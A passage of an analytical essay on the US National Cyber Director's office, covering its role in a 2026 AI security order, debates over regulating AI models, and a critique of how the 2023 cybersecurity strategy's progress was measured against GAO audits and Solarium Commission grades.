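Under the June order, the Treasury forms the clearinghouse, the NSA designates the models and CISA issues directives to civilian agencies. The National Cyber Director leads no task under the order but advises on each of these three, coordinates with the budget office on grants and acts as the White House chief of staff's channel for consultation on the testing framework.

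That supports much of Frazier's criticism. He argued that ONCD did not appear to be using its expertise to coordinate the response to AI. He cited Bessent's outsized influence and Cairncross's lack of a technical background, which Cairncross had admitted at his confirmation hearing. He also noted that Trump's budget would keep the office at 85 full-time staff while cutting its funding by $3 million.

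Some of this evidence is weak. Frazier relied on press reports of private disputes, and his article, which described the order as "on the back burner", came out the day Trump signed it. Cairncross's background is not decisive either, since Chris Inglis, the first director and a recognised specialist, endorsed him. Ferren had judged in March that ONCD seemed to have more authority under Trump than before. Cairncross's office also ran practical projects, including pilots to protect rural hospitals and defence infrastructure.

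Frazier drew on an earlier argument by John Costello and Mark Montgomery that the office has few powers of its own, so a director's influence depends on the president's confidence. Cairncross reportedly lost that confidence after clashes over AI security.

As a remedy, Frazier proposed modeling the National Cyber Director's role on that of the US Trade Representative. Congress created that post's forerunner in 1962 because it did not want foreign policy to dominate trade talks, and by the end of the 1970s the office had gained "primary responsibility" for trade policy. Frazier would give the National Cyber Director primary responsibility for cyber strategy, the lead in responding to new cyber risks, and authority to check that agencies' regulations do not conflict. He also wanted more technical experts in the office and more oversight of agencies' cyber spending.

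This would settle some disputes between agencies and clarify whom Congress should question when the response is slow. But it would not have stopped the president from withdrawing the May draft after a private appeal, because no statute can make him consult his cyber director first.

Coordination was still a problem in the autumn. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project, although the June order had assigned the agency several tasks. Ferren reported that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce by March.

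### Old flaws and the case against regulation

At a conference on 10 September, Cairncross said that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" by writing code and finding flaws, but had "dragged to the surface" decades-old weaknesses. He blamed these on underfunding and neglect of basic security. A senior FBI official took a similar view at the same event, and CISA's director, Nick Andersen, called for very significant changes "in quick succession".

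Cairncross was right that many of the flaws are older than today's AI, but a flaw's age is a poor guide to its danger. An error that has sat unnoticed in a water company's software for twenty years does no harm until somebody finds it, and AI makes such errors easier to find. Basic security measures, such as installing updates promptly, also help less when attackers learn of a flaw before the software's maker does. Cairncross seemed to accept that speed matters, since he described the United States and its allies as "buying time" to secure their systems.

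Cairncross still opposed heavier regulation. He said on 1 October, according to Starks, that once the government gets directly involved it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", and that this is hard to reverse. He thought it would slow innovation while the United States was ahead. Some members of Congress and some AI executives wanted rules, and the Hugging Face break-in had strengthened their case. Cairncross replied that engineering work to prevent such incidents had since increased "by an order of magnitude", but he gave no figures.

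The worry about reversibility is reasonable, because a rule written for the models of 2026 could be obsolete within a year and agencies seldom repeal rules quickly. Sacks's argument that companies already cooperate is less convincing against the June order, which is voluntary. Using it against compulsory testing means assuming that companies will keep cooperating when a delay makes them lose customers. Ferren's point about security spending also applies here, because a company that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the damage.

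The risk of delaying releases for testing therefore depends largely on how far ahead of China the United States is. Sacks had reportedly warned in May that the lead was narrow. Cairncross called it "significant" in October, though he said Chinese companies were closing in by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If he was right about the lead, a few weeks of testing before each release would threaten it less than Sacks had suggested.

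## Progress on the strategy: task counts, agency metrics and outside audits

The main evidence for the claim that American cybersecurity improved in 2023 is a count of finished tasks from the 2023 Strategy's Implementation Plan.

### How the plan tracks work

The strategy has five pillars, including defending critical infrastructure and disrupting attackers, divided into 27 objectives. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) divides these objectives into 69 initiatives. Each initiative has a number that identifies its pillar and objective, and a deadline given as a quarter of the federal fiscal year. One agency is responsible for each initiative, though others can contribute. For example, the FBI leads initiative 2.1.5, which falls under the first objective of the second pillar.

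ONCD staff met with the agencies every month to check progress, according to GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024), an audit of the strategy and the plan. They also set more detailed milestones in documents that the agencies shared, and could take disputes as high as deputy secretaries. GAO had drafted a recommendation to improve coordination but withdrew it after the office explained these procedures. The procedures look like a sound way to make agencies keep their promises, but they were not designed to measure security.

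### The 92% figure

The Office of the National Cyber Director reported that 33 of the 36 initiatives (92%) due by the second quarter of 2024 were finished. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Version 2 of the National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2024) specifies that this means the fiscal year, whose second quarter ended on 31 March. Another 33 initiatives had later due dates, and the office described them as on track.

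Agencies had therefore finished 48% of the 69 initiatives in Version 1. The 92% measures how well they were keeping to the schedule. Neither figure reflects how important or difficult the tasks were.

Three initiatives were still unfinished:

- 1.5.1, an action plan to keep securing the unclassified systems of civilian agencies, led by the White House budget office;
- 2.1.5, increasing the speed and scale of operations to disrupt attackers, led by the FBI;
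- 3.5.1, a proposal to put the security requirements of a 2021 executive order into federal purchasing rules, also led by the budget office.

Coker (2024) said in *National Cyber Director Coker Remarks at the McCrary Institute at Auburn University* that 14 agencies had led the 36 initiatives. His office led 11 of them, more than any other agency, and reported all 11 as complete, so it was assessing its own work on nearly a third of the initiatives.

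The office also wrote that agencies had completed the 33 initiatives "on time", but this seems inconsistent with its own account of initiative 5.1.2, which called for publishing an international cyber strategy. The State Department released that strategy in May 2024, after the deadline. Perhaps the office counted the initiative as complete once the text was finished. The delay hardly matters for security, but it suggests that the office applied the deadline loosely.

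Version 2 brought the total to 100 initiatives and the number of lead agencies to 24. Of the 100 initiatives, 67 were still open: 31 new ones, 33 with later due dates and three that were overdue. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024) does not reliably identify the overdue three, because it defines "completed" initiatives by their due date, which, taken literally, includes overdue ones. The posture report marks those three with asterisks.

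### What counts as finished

A count of tasks measures what the government did (output), not whether security improved as a result (outcome), for example through fewer or less damaging intrusions. Judging by their titles, about 20 of the 36 initiatives end in a document, a proposal or a study.

Initiative 2.1.4 required the Justice Department to propose legislation against cybercrime. The department could finish the task even if Congress ignored the proposal. Under 3.6.1, the Treasury assessed whether the country needs a federal insurance response to a catastrophic cyberattack and concluded that the question needed further exploration. ONCD marked its own exploratory task on software liability, 3.3.1, as complete, yet Version 2 contains a new initiative, 3.3.5, with the same title.

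The posture report describes initiative 3.2.1 more clearly than the plan does. In Version 2 of the plan, the initiative's title is to "implement" purchasing requirements for internet-connected devices, so a reader who saw it listed as completed might think the requirements were in force. In the posture report, its title is to publish a notice of proposed rulemaking, which is only an early step towards a rule.

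Starting with documents makes some sense, since agencies need a plan before they can carry it out. Version 2 contains several of the next steps. For example, it requires the Defense Department to implement the cyber strategy that the first version required it to publish. The State Department's international strategy has a similar follow-up. If agencies had completed most of these later tasks, a second posture report could have made a stronger case than the first.

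A few of the 36 initiatives called for more than paperwork, but it is hard to tell what completing them meant. The FBI had one initiative to speed up and expand operations against ransomware and another for disruption operations in general. The office counted the ransomware initiative as finished and the general one as unfinished, but gave no baseline or target for either. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that the government had increased the "speed, scale, and impact" of its disruption campaigns, although the initiative to do that was still open.

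### Federal agencies' own defences

Better evidence comes from the quarterly measurements that agencies report under federal information-security law. The office used them to describe the large civilian agencies at the end of 2023. On average, these agencies had software to detect intrusions on 92% of their devices, such as laptops and servers, and had filled 91% of their cybersecurity posts.

Most agencies increased their use of login methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key that a fake website cannot copy, and ten increased it by at least 20%. Several increased their encryption of data by more than 10%, and five had reached an "advanced" level of record-keeping on all their most valuable systems.

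These figures come closer to the legal definition of posture than the task count does. Secure logins help an agency protect itself, and monitoring software and good records help it detect an intruder. But the figures still measure equipment and staffing rather than outcomes. An agency can have monitoring software on every laptop and still miss an attack because nobody reads the alerts.

The averages also obscure differences between agencies, and the office did not say which were furthest behind. At 92% coverage, a department with 100,000 devices would have 8,000 unmonitored, and an intruder may need access to only one. The office also did not specify whether the 20% increase in secure logins was in percentage points. If it was a relative increase, a rise from 10% to 12% of an agency's systems would count as 20%.

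An agency can raise the staffing figure by abolishing vacant posts, and the figure does not show whether hiring programmes work. In a GAO audit reported by the trade publication ExecutiveGov, 22 agencies said they had initiatives to strengthen their cyber workforce, but only nine had evaluated any aspect of the initiatives' costs, benefits or performance. ONCD's workforce strategy did not require them to do so.

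Most importantly, all of these measurements cover federal agencies, not the water companies, hospitals and power grids that worried the office most in its threat assessment.

### Warnings and takedowns

For the rest of the country the office mainly listed activities. Some of its figures come closer to outcomes than others.

| Figure | What it counts | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,754 devices in 2023 | Devices open to ransomware that CISA warned infrastructure operators about | Output |
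| 22 deployments in 2023 | Military missions to find malicious activity on partner countries' networks | Output |
| 92% coverage | Federal agencies' devices with intrusion-monitoring software | In between |
| 91% of posts filled | Cybersecurity staff in place at federal agencies | In between |
| Over 400 attacks prevented by July 2023 | Ransomware attempts that CISA said its warnings had stopped | Close to an outcome |
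| 71% success rate in 2023 | An FBI team's efforts to freeze, seize and return victims' money | Close to an outcome |

The number of vulnerable devices would be much more useful if the office had also reported how many of them the owners repaired, because a water company that ignores a warning is as exposed as before. The claim to have prevented 400 attacks is more relevant, but it depends on CISA's judgement that the attacks would otherwise have succeeded. The FBI's 71% figure concerns recovery, one of the five abilities in the legal definition, but the office did not say whether it meant 71% of cases or of money.

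The office also described operations against criminal gangs and foreign states. In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted the Hive ransomware gang, which had claimed over 1,500 victims in more than 80 countries. The FBI had got into the gang's networks, taken its decryption keys and given them to victims, who could then unlock their files without paying. In February 2024, the United States and its partners disrupted LockBit, a gang that had claimed over 2,000 victims, and Britain and the FBI developed ways to decrypt some of the encrypted files.

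Victims who got their files back benefited, but the victim counts measure how large the gangs were. The office did not report how many people used the decryption keys or how soon the criminals resumed work elsewhere. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose in 2023 despite the operation against Hive, though they might have risen faster without it.

In January 2024, the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted, with a court's permission, a network of hijacked home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers used to conceal their access to American infrastructure. The disruption made the hackers' work harder but did not by itself remove them from the networks they had already entered.

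The office wrote that disruption campaigns alone could not defeat ransomware but could have a "meaningful impact". The report does not measure that impact.

### GAO's criticism and the office's replies

In February 2024, three months before the posture report came out, GAO judged the strategy and plan against six characteristics of a good national strategy. GAO found that they fully met four but fell short on the other two because they had no outcome measures or cost estimates.

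ONCD's staff told the auditors that they would measure overall performance by the percentage of initiatives completed on time. They accepted that outcome measures would be valuable but said that none existed in the cybersecurity field. The office therefore knew the limits of its measure when it published the 92% figure. Dylan Presman, its director for budget and assessment, had described a more ambitious aim, saying that the strategy would include ways to measure the performance of agencies and of the country as a whole, according to the R Street Institute's *White House to incorporate performance metrics into national cybersecurity strategy*.

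GAO thought outcome measures were feasible for some initiatives and gave examples. The office could count the alerts resulting from the new incident-reporting rule and ask users whether the alerts had improved their security. It could track how many disruption campaigns the government ran and how quickly. It could also use Treasury data on the value of ransomware incidents, which was about $886 million in 2021.

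The office replied that these were also output measures and that measuring outcomes remained an open research problem. It was right about the number of alerts and campaigns, but less convincing about the Treasury's figures on harm to victims and about the survey, which at least covered whether anything had changed.

Even so, the Treasury's data show why the office was cautious. The Treasury's total for 2021 is about 18 times the $49.2 million in losses that victims reported to the FBI that year. The two agencies collect different information, so both figures could be right, but a government free to choose between them afterward could probably find a trend to suit its argument. An outcome measure is useful only if the office commits to one source and one method in advance.

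The office first told GAO that estimating the cost of the whole plan was unrealistic because much of the spending was part of agencies' ordinary budgets. It then argued that budget rules stop agencies from disclosing spending plans for future years. GAO agreed that not every initiative needed an estimate but thought some clearly did, such as hiring more cybercrime prosecutors. The disclosure rules are a good reason not to publish such estimates, but they don't explain why officials could not prepare them for internal use. Without them, nobody can judge whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

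### Whether the office agreed

GAO's documents differ on how ONCD responded to the recommendation on outcome measures. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to Sean Cairncross a month after the Senate confirmed him as director, states that the office "partially agreed" with the recommendation. The original audit states more precisely that the office partially agreed with the finding but agreed with the recommendation. GAO seems to have merged the two responses in the letter.

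In July 2024 the office said it would look for initiatives that suited outcome measures and use validated measures where they existed. It briefed GAO on its approach in February 2025, and that August it promised to include the measures in a 2026 update to the Implementation Plan. It continued to reject cost estimates.

GAO still listed both recommendations as open in August 2026, but the latest entry on either was a year old, so it is unclear whether the office has produced the promised measures. The measures were meant for a plan to carry out Biden's strategy, which Trump replaced in March 2026. Cairncross, who received the letter, is now leaving, so his successor will be responsible for keeping the promise.

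### The case for a baseline

Supporters of the 2024 report can answer some of this criticism by arguing that even imperfect numbers are worth publishing as a baseline for the next edition. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argued that yearly comparisons would also help direct money where it was needed and give Congress a better basis for oversight.

Some of the numbers can serve as baselines. A later report could compare its figures for monitoring software and filled posts with the 92% and 91% of 2023, if the definitions stayed the same. It could do the same with the FBI's success rate. For secure logins and encryption, though, the office published only the size of the increases, not the levels agencies had reached, so a later reader would not know the starting point. The task count is even less useful as a baseline because a new strategy brings a new list of tasks.

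The Cipher Brief's piece also called for a more critical look at agencies and sectors that lag behind, naming water and agriculture. This would be an improvement, because a national average can rise while small water companies remain just as vulnerable, and attackers can choose the weakest target.

### A count that can go down

The successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission has separately graded progress on the commission's 82 recommendations from March 2020 every year since 2021. The share fully implemented rose from 22% in 2021 to 48% in 2024, then fell to 35% in 2025, according to Ma and Montgomery. On 82 recommendations, the 2025 decline is from 39 to 29. CyberScoop noted that the 2025 assessment was the first of the five to find the country going backwards. No 2026 edition has turned up.

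Ma and Montgomery blamed budget and staff cuts, changes of priority and a lack of stable leadership. In August 2025, for example, the Director of National Intelligence announced the closure of a centre that coordinated intelligence on cyber threats and gave infrastructure companies monthly classified briefings. The administration had also abolished an advisory council that gave companies legal protection when they shared information with the government, and some companies cut back their contacts as a result.

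The 35% and ONCD's 92% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the office exaggerated. The 92% covers only tasks due by March 2024, while the Solarium figure covers every recommendation, whether or not anyone had promised to carry it out by a certain date. Most of ONCD's tasks were also within the power of federal agencies, whereas many of the commission's recommendations need Congress, which has shown no interest, for example, in creating select committees on cybersecurity. Agencies had finished 48% of Version 1 by May 2024, the same percentage as that year's Solarium score, but the two figures measure different lists.

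The counts also differ in how they handle reversals. An initiative that ONCD has marked as complete will normally remain complete, because a step such as publishing a strategy is not later undone. Ma and Montgomery can downgrade a recommendation when an agency loses the money or people to carry it out, so their count gives a better warning of decline.

Ma and Montgomery's assessment measures actions rather than outcomes. They count a recommendation as implemented once a law has passed, the president has issued an executive order or someone has taken "other definitive action". Their grades also involve judgement, and Montgomery was the commission's executive director, so he is assessing support for an agenda he helped to write. They wrote that more than three-quarters of a longer list of 116 recommendations were implemented or nearly so, but their chart shows 68% for those two grades combined.

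### Tracking the 2026 Strategy

The Congressional Research Service found no action plan for Trump's strategy, but it looked only five days after the strategy's release, too early to tell whether the public would get a plan to track. Biden's administration published its plan four months after its strategy.

An action plan would need to name an agency and a due date for each task to allow the kind of count that Coker's office made. Executive orders can provide some of this information. The June 2026 order set a deadline for the clearinghouse for software flaws, so when the White House announced the clearinghouse, outsiders could see that the task was done and roughly when. But if the administration acts through separate orders, nobody will have a full list of tasks from which to calculate the percentage completed.

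The government could also measure outcomes for the clearinghouse, which is meant to get flaws repaired sooner. It could publish the typical time between a report of a serious flaw and the release of a patch, and the share of infrastructure operators that had installed the patch within a month of its release. Both figures would be easier to interpret than the number of agencies that had met a deadline.
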